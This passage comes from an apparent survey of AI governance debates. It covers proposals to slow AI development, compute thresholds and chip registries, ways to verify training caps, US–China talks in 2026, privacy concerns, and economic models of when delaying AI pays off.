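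The critic replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty placed no controls on the weapons of the five countries that already had them. Those countries had an immediate interest in preventing others from getting nuclear weapons, and many of the states most able to build a bomb were already under American protection. A halt to developing better chips would disadvantage every country that signed, including those leading in chip development.

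The critic's argument is stronger. The nuclear record suggests that leading countries can keep most others from acquiring a difficult technology, but there is little reason in it to expect leading countries to stop improving their own. Branwen himself notes that the United States chose an arms race when it was the only nuclear power, even though the case for preventing one was clearer than the case for slowing chips. Advocates can still cite other precedents, since Grace has listed many valuable technologies that people have held back.

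Scher and colleagues build their draft agreement around the same problem. They estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expect that leaders who understood the danger would want one, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Like Grace's argument about ruin, their hope for a halt therefore depends on changing what governments believe.

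Like Tomasik, the AI Futures Project thinks a slower United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal, so it thinks the United States could usefully start alone. The Project would let regulators relax the limits if China accelerated, which might make a slowdown easier to accept at home but would also make it less dependable. Support has also spread to people inside the industry. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

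### The difficulty of drawing narrow lines

Some advocates prefer broad measures because they doubt that governments can write workable narrow ones. One writer argued that governments had failed to control cryptography while information technology advanced rapidly, and that rules aimed at particular kinds of AI would probably fail too. The writer suggested slowing whole sectors, such as information technology and biotechnology, or perhaps economic growth, and cited the worldwide slump then under way as evidence that growth could be slowed. But nobody had planned that slump, and most governments said they were trying to end it.

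The problem also arises within AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that because nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Scher and colleagues would restrict both large training runs and research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise make up for limits on one with progress in the other. They would extend the restrictions to any other approach to AI that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. They hope to keep the research ban relatively narrow, "even if it must be somewhat broad within AI".

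Regulators would find it particularly hard to separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two, and companies know more about their own projects than regulators do. The simplest rule it proposes, which is also one of its bluntest, would require companies to spend all their computing power on running AI for outside customers, leaving none for training new models.

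However, it does not conclude that regulators must always use such blunt rules. Another of its proposals would require companies to use perhaps a quarter of their computing power for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to make its AI more capable would pay for the work and then have to give the benefit to its competitors, so regulators would not have to classify every experiment. The difficulty of drawing a line is therefore a weaker argument for broad restrictions than it first appears, because a rule can sometimes remove the reward for crossing the line.

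### Limits on the chips themselves

Since Berglas proposed banning faster chips, others have suggested different ways to limit chip performance. In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, Burns (2024) wants to stop manufacturers from packing ever more transistors into a small area. He argues for "computational sufficiency", meaning as much computing as people need and no more. His main reasons are energy use and cost. Densely packed transistors get hot, and manufacturers have had to add increasingly elaborate cooling. He does not propose a particular limit and expects the details to emerge as governments regulate.

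Burns's limit might do little to slow AI. He says graphics processors succeeded partly because they were much less tightly packed than ordinary processors, so a limit on density might affect other computers first. AI companies could also buy more chips to make up for weaker ones. The limit might also work against his aim of saving energy. Computations per unit of electricity doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009, which Burns attributes to denser packing.

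A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* targets AI directly. Article VIII would restrict "Design of more performant or more efficient AI chips", along with advances in making such chips or their components. An international body would decide which research governments had to monitor and which they had to ban, and it could change these categories later. Countries would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. The treaty is meant to stop improvement at whatever level it had reached, rather than set a maximum speed.

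The website predicts little effect on consumer hardware because AI chips are specialised. That is plausible if governments only stop AI chip production, but less so if they also ban advances in fabrication. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges that AI chips and phone chips share some manufacturing infrastructure, so better methods of making one would often help with the other. This part of the treaty could therefore slow computing much more widely.

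Plan A might eventually restrict consumer chips as well. The concern is that production could grow until someone could acquire computing power equal to 5 or 10 per cent of all the consumer hardware of 2026 without attracting attention. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that new rules would be considered if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could cap the number of ordinary chips and let companies trade permits for them, require new designs that cannot be used to train AI, or combine the two by capping ordinary chips while allowing unlimited production of the redesigned ones.

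## The view that only selected inputs should be restricted

Advocates of targeted restriction would control an input that dangerous AI requires and leave most science and industry alone. Nearly all of them choose compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, which engineers count in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Compute governance means rules on the supply, location or use of AI computing hardware.

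Supporters of this view expect restrictions on selected inputs to succeed where a general slowdown would fail, partly because fewer people would lose out. Scher and colleagues, for example, would let everyone keep using existing AI models and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Regulators would also have fewer parties to police, since training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies own. Because chips are physical objects, inspectors can find and count them.

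Supporters of restricting compute disagree about the purpose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium and want to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. They think voluntary pauses cannot stop great powers from competing and expect the threat of sabotage to restrain those powers instead. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, prescribe no policy and disagree among themselves about which uses of compute governance are desirable, but one use they list is changing the overall pace of AI progress. Restricting a single input can therefore slow a whole field if governments set the limit low enough.

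In most industries, regulators restrict harmful products and uses and leave development alone. Sastry and colleagues think this would be inadequate for the most dangerous AI. A trained model runs on fairly little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves could take a model that its owner had kept private. Some damage also spreads far beyond the place of use, for example if somebody circulated a pathogen that a model had designed. Training is easier to watch because it needs so many chips. This argument does not apply to small specialised models, some of which could also be dangerous, and Sastry and colleagues accept that governments would probably need other rules for those.

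### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies supply it.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI training takes place in data centres that can cover several football fields and need a great deal of power and cooling. Only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing, and because most data centres run ordinary software, anyone monitoring them has to distinguish the AI work from the rest.

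Computer chips are excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Capacity that one user occupies is also unavailable to everyone else. An algorithm has neither feature. Once a researcher publishes it, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

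Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. There is no comparable measure of researchers' skill. Citation counts, for instance, favour older scientists and vary between fields.

The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, strengthens the other three, because a regulator can begin with a few factories and follow the chips from there. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate data, algorithms and talent high on none, and trained models high only on concentration, since few organisations can produce the best ones. These ratings are judgements about feasibility. They suggest that governments could control compute more easily than the alternatives, but controlling it lowers the risk only while dangerous AI needs a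 lot of compute.

### From lithography machines to data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the manufacturing end of the chain as it stood in July 2026. The table's figures for chip design and cloud computing come from Sastry and colleagues and are about two years older.

| Stage | What it contributes | Who dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML alone |
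| Fabs | Turn silicon wafers into processors | TSMC, with almost all advanced processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor quickly enough for AI | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory in one unit | TSMC, with no rival at comparable scale |
| Accelerator design | Specifies the AI chip that the fab makes | Nvidia, with over 90 per cent of data-centre graphics processors |
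| Cloud computing | Rents out the finished chips in data centres | A few large providers |

Nvidia's share excludes accelerators other than graphics processors, such as those Google designs for its own use. ASML's position is harder to challenge because its extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a fab could make high-end chips without these machines, though much less efficiently.

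Rules at the earlier stages are easier to enforce because they involve fewer companies, but they also cover far more activity that nobody considers dangerous. A cloud provider, by contrast, can refuse a single customer without affecting the others.

AI chips also spread to many owners after they leave the factory, so a government that waits until then to restrict them has many more parties to deal with. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

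### The instruments and what they need

The least restrictive option is to require reports of any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. Developers would report their own runs, and cloud providers could report their customers' runs, so regulators could compare the two. Both would need an agreed method of counting compute, and Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully standardised one.

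Several laws already use a training-compute threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, although it may argue that the model is an exception. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by relabelling part of the training. None of the three laws limits the size of a training run.

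A licence goes further, because the developer must get permission before training starts. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found approval before training in four of them. The licensing authority would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. It would also need a way to detect training runs by developers who never applied. Three of the proposals would reduce inspectors' work by putting the licence in the chip's firmware (its built-in software), so that the chip would stop working without a valid licence.

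Cloud providers could check who their customers are, as banks do, and refuse those who pose a danger. Only two of the eight proposals include this, although many AI developers rent their chips. Providers would have to share records, because a customer could open accounts with several companies and keep each account small. They would also have to find out who controls shell companies. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department adopted a related measure, restricting remote access to certain advanced chips as part of its export controls on China.

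Chip registries are more popular, appearing in seven of the eight proposals. Each chip would enter the registry at the factory, and its owners would report every later sale. A registry works only if somebody checks that the chips are where the owners say they are. One way is to send a chip a message that only it can answer and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding geolocation through new firmware a well-defined technical task and enforcement the harder problem. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install the firmware.

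Governments could also restrict what the hardware can do. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on the connections between chips, which would leave each chip useful on its own but make it hard to combine thousands of them for training. This would need less monitoring than a reporting rule, but manufacturers would have to build the limits in before sale and make them hard to remove.

The strictest option is a treaty that caps training compute. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. To make these limits enforceable, the agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025,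 outside monitored facilities.

### One training run

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity the developer actually uses, times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, uses 40 per cent of their capacity and trains for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds:

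10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The same chips would reach the various thresholds after very different times.

| Threshold | What happens there | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring begin under the draft agreement | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The draft agreement prohibits the run | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | European regulators presume systemic risk | 29 days |
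| 10²⁶ FLOP | The Californian and New York laws apply | 289 days |

The 90-day run is therefore about 31 times the treaty limit and three times the European threshold, but less than a third of the American one. The developer would need about 32,000 chips to cross the American threshold in 90 days.

Scher and colleagues set their limit below the compute used to train some existing models. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, and the agreement would have prohibited both. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous capability, and because they consider it much worse to set the limit too high than too low. They also expect developers to get more from the same amount of compute by the time an agreement takes effect.

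The limit of 16 chips would help enforce the prohibition quite well. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and its owner uses 40 per cent of that, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would reach 10²² in 18 days, so a small company could carry out a run that needed approval on hardware that nobody monitored. Regulators would have to enforce the lower threshold by other means, such as whistleblowers and inspections.

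### Checking another country's chips

Governments that distrust each other would not accept a cap without some way to verify it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks for inspectors: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure all new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that have been hidden.

For the first task, inspectors could work on site and install tamper-proof cameras. They could also distinguish a large training run from serving customers by measuring a facility's power use and network traffic. If a developer declared its training runs, inspectors could rerun parts of them and compare the results. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be sufficient, because cutting the power would work even if everything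 else failed.

Some of these methods are still undeveloped. Scher and colleagues say techniques for checking chips remotely are at an early stage. The agreement they propose would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access, while its members developed tamper-resistant mechanisms for the chips. Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that some compute-governance ideas were in pilot use and others still needed fundamental research. Much of the case for verification depends on methods that have not been tested against a state determined to defeat them.

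New chips are easier to control than existing ones because few factories make them and an advanced factory is hard to hide. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether, which would be costly but would involve only a handful of factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third task, finding hidden chips, to fail first. Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. It searched only for large facilities, and intelligence agencies with access to sales records and informants could find many more. Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If only 200,000 of them were hidden, they would fill 20 clusters the size of the one in the example.

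Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The cluster in the example is therefore about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt and could still break the treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Governments that adopted this limit would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and electricity data to find violations at smaller data centres.

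Some plans ignore existing chips, on the grounds that new ones will soon greatly outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their argument about the number of chips seems right for a cap as low as theirs, but if a dangerous run needed a million chips, governments could safely overlook a few thousand.

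Verification also cannot stop a country from openly leaving an agreement. A country that kept its chips could start a large training run quickly, leaving the others little time to respond with sanctions or sabotage. If everyone had dismantled their chips and factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still chose to keep the chips, because people could keep using existing AI and more governments might join.

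### Talks between the United States and China

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether verification is technically possible and leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems depend most on the United States and China. Their governments began to discuss AI risks more seriously in 2026, but the discussions were much narrower in scope than any of the treaty drafts.

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).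 Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

Even this channel would need new rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. In the same article, *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former White House official Chris McGuire suggested that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, though he thought talks could still build confidence. Scher and colleagues would also begin with confidence-building and transparency measures, so an incident channel could be an early step towards the kind of agreement they want.

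Before the next summit, which was held in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue should also help the countries share good practice in testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. After Presidents Trump and Xi met there on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

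At his meeting with Trump, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. But the American rule on remote access to chips had appeared three days earlier, and two Chinese ministries had objected to it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the main remaining disputes. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

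By late November 2026, the two governments had announced no limit on training runs and no inspections of each other's data centres, and Trump had declared that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The talks offer some evidence that rivals can discuss AI accidents, but very little that they would accept a cap. They also show why compute governance would be difficult between these two countries in particular, since a treaty would require China to let inspectors count its chips while the United States uses its position in the supply chain to limit how many China can have.

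### Privacy, concentrated power and misuse

Anyone who monitors chips learns something about what people do with them. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could threaten personal privacy and expose commercial or strategic secrets. Leaks would worry governments most under a treaty, because foreign inspectors would work inside their most advanced data centres.

As their main safeguard, Sastry and colleagues propose excluding small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI, so the rules would never apply to most people. They also recommend techniques that would let a developer prove a fact about a training run, such as its size, without revealing the data or the model. Such proofs would answer much of the objection if they worked reliably, but until they do, inspectors will have to see more information than they need.

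Critics also fear that whoever controls compute would decide who may build AI. A licensing authority could favour established companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff, or refuse applicants for political reasons. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches that could disable chips remotely. Whoever controlled such a switch could use it to enforce an agreement, or to shut down the computers of a rival or a domestic opponent.

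Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of AI researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence built by a private company. To limit abuse, they suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. They note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research.

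The comparison will persuade people who expect someone to build a controllable superintelligence soon. It gives others less reason to accept the new powers, and the fact that surveillance is already extensive hardly shows that more would be safe. Multilateral control would also be weaker than it sounds. The draft agreement gives authority to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so the governments most able to abuse the rules would also supervise them.

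Sastry and colleagues recommend more general safeguards, saying that governments should use these controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs, review the list of controlled hardware regularly, and attach legal and procedural protections to every measure. Regular review could remove chips that have become harmless from the list, but it could also extend the rules to smaller computers as algorithms improve. Regulators might therefore come under the most pressure to abandon the exclusion of small-scale computing, the safeguard that protects most people's privacy.

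Scher and colleagues propose a ban on algorithmic research, partly to stop the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model from falling. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and would verify the ban through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, say that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit the governance of talent. Someone who supports controls on chips can reject controls on researchers, but must then expect that amount to keep falling.

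## The view that slowing progress raises risk or costs too much

Opponents of slowing progress raise different objections to different measures. One is that economic growth may pay for safety, which counts mainly against a general slowdown. Another is that any slowdown that delays advanced AI, whether broad or limited to AI, also delays its potential benefits. Limits on AI alone may also allow computing power to accumulate while they are in place, and may give dangerous powers to whoever enforces them.

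### Growth that pays for safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a simple model in which the hazard rate, the yearly chance of a man-made existential catastrophe, depends only on the level of technology. Technology passes through each level once, so the total risk depends on how dangerous each level is and how long people stay there. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level. It may raise the yearly risk at the time by bringing a more dangerous level forward, but it still lowers the total risk if the hazard rate eventually declines fast enough towards zero. If the hazard rate never declines that fast, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress.

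Stagnation is the worst choice in this world, because people who stay at one level of technology face its risk every year forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they repeated the century enough times, they would presumably not survive.

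Nothing so far explains why the hazard rate should fall. The answer in the paper is that people will pay to lower it once they are rich. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here δ is the hazard rate, A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest, 1 − x, for safety, either by paying for things such as pandemic detection or by forgoing risky products. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, β measures how strongly restraint lowers it, and δ̄ is a scaling constant.

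With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves, and the two changes together halve the hazard. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so people can always become safer without consuming less if they spend all their new output on safety.

A planner chooses x each year by weighing consumption against the value of surviving. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up none and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so beyond a certain point the planner gives up a growing share. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve some economists draw for pollution as countries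 develop. Faster growth makes the richer, safer years come sooner. It can also lower the risk immediately, because a planner who expects a better future gives up more consumption to protect it.

In their simulation, year 0 is 1949 and year 75 is the present. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year and today's hazard rate is 0.1 per cent. The hazard rate rises for about another 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from now is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Under these assumptions, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The dangerous period lasts for centuries, but many people who want to slow AI expect the danger within decades or less.

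Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites sharp rises in health's share of spending and in research on alternative energy. But patients benefit from health care themselves, and soon, so their spending is a weak guide to what they would pay to prevent an extinction that may never happen.

### Which assumptions reverse the result

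Faster growth lowers risk in the model partly because the planner responds so well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Shulman and Thornley's argument that real governments respond far less well, even by the standards of people who give little weight to the distant future. AI companies in a race may do even worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that shape the balance between speed and safety. The response could also come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that an AI's values might become fixed before anyone realised that rising consumption was increasing the risk.

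Acceleration can also be disastrous if safety improves with time rather than with wealth. In one example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the risk at any moment is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks with the square of time. If technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the total risk is finite and people may survive, but faster growth makes the total risk infinite and survival impossible. Yudkowsky's case for slower growth similarly assumes that safety research takes a certain amount of calendar time.

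The result changes again if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it (a step risk). Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by including the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ, in the hazard equation. When ζ is 1 and nobody responds to the danger, each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way, so moving faster brings the risks forward without changing the total. When ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, and acceleration raises the total risk.

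The planner's response makes this reversal less likely. Once the planner is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration raises the total risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's β of 2 and γ of 1.5, that limit is 5. A limit this high depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases, rather than measures each laboratory needs separately, such as protective equipment. The earlier result also depends on γ, because people have no chance of surviving indefinitely unless γ is above 1.

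In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that technological development can reduce the risk from dangerous technologies that already exist. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Stopping altogether is safest if existing technology is harmless and only new steps are dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for acceleration also assumes that everything speeds up together, so it does not cover a burst of AI progress while vaccines, institutions and safety research stay where they were. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the model in an early draft treated consumption as the source of the danger, when new technology plausibly drives the worst risks. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell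 and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands his criticism. But people in the model still reduce risk by giving up consumption, which helps only if money can make the technology safe in time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulation of risky technologies. In their equation, a ban on a dangerous product lowers x, while a general slowdown lowers the growth of A, and one of their main reasons for wanting growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner. Someone who accepts the model should usually oppose a general slowdown but could support tight limits on AI chips, as long as the limits barely slowed other technology and did not backfire. Critics say export controls do backfire, by strengthening Chinese suppliers.

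### Moving everything forward

In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) argues that faster progress would make people better off over the next century or so, but would not necessarily improve the long-run future. Progress must eventually reach physical limits, after which an earlier start no longer makes anyone richer. If the world of 1800 had been replaced with that of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same events would have followed a hundred years earlier. People also create nearly all the dangers that could permanently change their future, so faster progress brings forward these dangers and the means of solving them at almost the same rate.

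Christiano concluded that the mix of progress matters about ten times as much as its overall speed. This is a reason against both a general slowdown and a general acceleration, since neither would do much to improve the long run. A slowdown would also leave living people and their children much worse off.

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that advancing everything could be harmful. He imagines moving science, technology, culture and morals forward by one year, and argues that the effect depends on what ends human history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that history has ten years left and that life is worth 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. The advance skips the year worth 1. If an outside event such as the death of the sun fixes the end date, people gain a year worth 11 and the total rises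 to 65. If they destroy themselves on reaching a certain technology, the end also comes a year early and the total falls to 54.

Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not calling progress bad. He argues that historians' evidence of better lives cannot settle the question. In the growth model, faster progress could also prevent the end by getting people through a dangerous period before it kills them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have a less than 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, so the case for faster progress must rest mainly on escaping man-made dangers. Whether growth helps people escape them depends on the model chosen.

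### What people lose by waiting

Even a slowdown that made people safer might not be worth the lost growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In one of his examples, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner chooses how long to run the AI, and both the growth and the risk end when the planner stops. On one set of assumptions, the best choice is 40 years, over which incomes grow about 50-fold and the chance of extinction reaches about one in three.

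A short calculation reproduces these figures. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption but puts 1 per cent of the value of being alive at risk, so the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If it is worth six times as much at the start, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, it reaches ten times after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years.

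If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a γ of 2 instead of 1, the planner stops after only four and a half years. By then, consumption has grown by 57 per cent and the extinction risk is about 4 per cent, compared with one in three when γ is 1. A modest change in how much people value becoming richer therefore leads the planner to choose a fairly cautious policy.

However, the planner in Jones's model tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. In this simple version, waiting doesn't make AI safer, so the model can't be used to judge when a pause would be worthwhile. Tom Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* so that pauses could improve safety. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

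Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

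These limits come from comparing launching immediately with never launching. When people can wait for AI to become safer, Bostrom usually finds it best to wait a few years at most, and not at all if the initial risk is low. The longest delays make sense when safety improves fairly slowly, since a long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast and nearly useless if it improves very slowly.

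Bostrom would also put the delay late in development. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study a system with general intelligence, because until then they can study only its predecessors. In many of his scenarios, developers should reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in development. But developers would have to stop just when they had the most to gain by continuing, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

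Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people who are already alive. In a preface to the online version, he says that he set aside which timing would minimise existential risk. The omission matters to the argument about slowdowns because he had shown in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. Olle Häggström, another writer on AI risk, regards the paper as a case for accelerating AI and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

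### When a delay pays

For people who care mainly about humanity's survival, the main drawback of delaying AI is that another catastrophe might happen first. Suppose this background state risk is 0.2 per cent a year and safe AI would end it. The chance of getting through a 25-year delay is then 0.998²⁵, or about 95.1 per cent. The delay therefore improves humanity's chance of survival only if it cuts the step risk of the transition to AI by more than roughly 4.9 percentage points.

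The exact cut needed is slightly smaller when the transition is dangerous, because some background catastrophes would strike people who would not have survived the transition anyway. If the risk from the transition is 10 per cent without the delay, waiting 25 years has to bring it below 5.4 per cent.

| Background risk per year | Cost of a 25-year delay | Step risk must fall from 10 per cent to below |
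|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | 1.2 points | 8.9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 2.5 points | 7.7 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | 4.9 points | 5.4 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 11.8 points | No reduction is enough |

The best length of delay depends on how quickly the step risk falls. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent and shrinks by about 5 per cent of its current value each year. The first year of waiting lowers the step risk by about half a point, but the wait itself reduces the chance of survival by less than a fifth of a point. The gain from another year shrinks until it equals the added risk from waiting after about 19 years, when the step risk is just under 4 per cent. Waiting that long raises the overall chance of survival from 90 to 92.5 per cent. Waiting 25 years raises it to 92.4 per cent, so in this example waiting six years too long makes very little difference.

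*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes a similar calculation with different assumptions and finds that an AI risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles, so developers might launch too early even if they feared for their lives.

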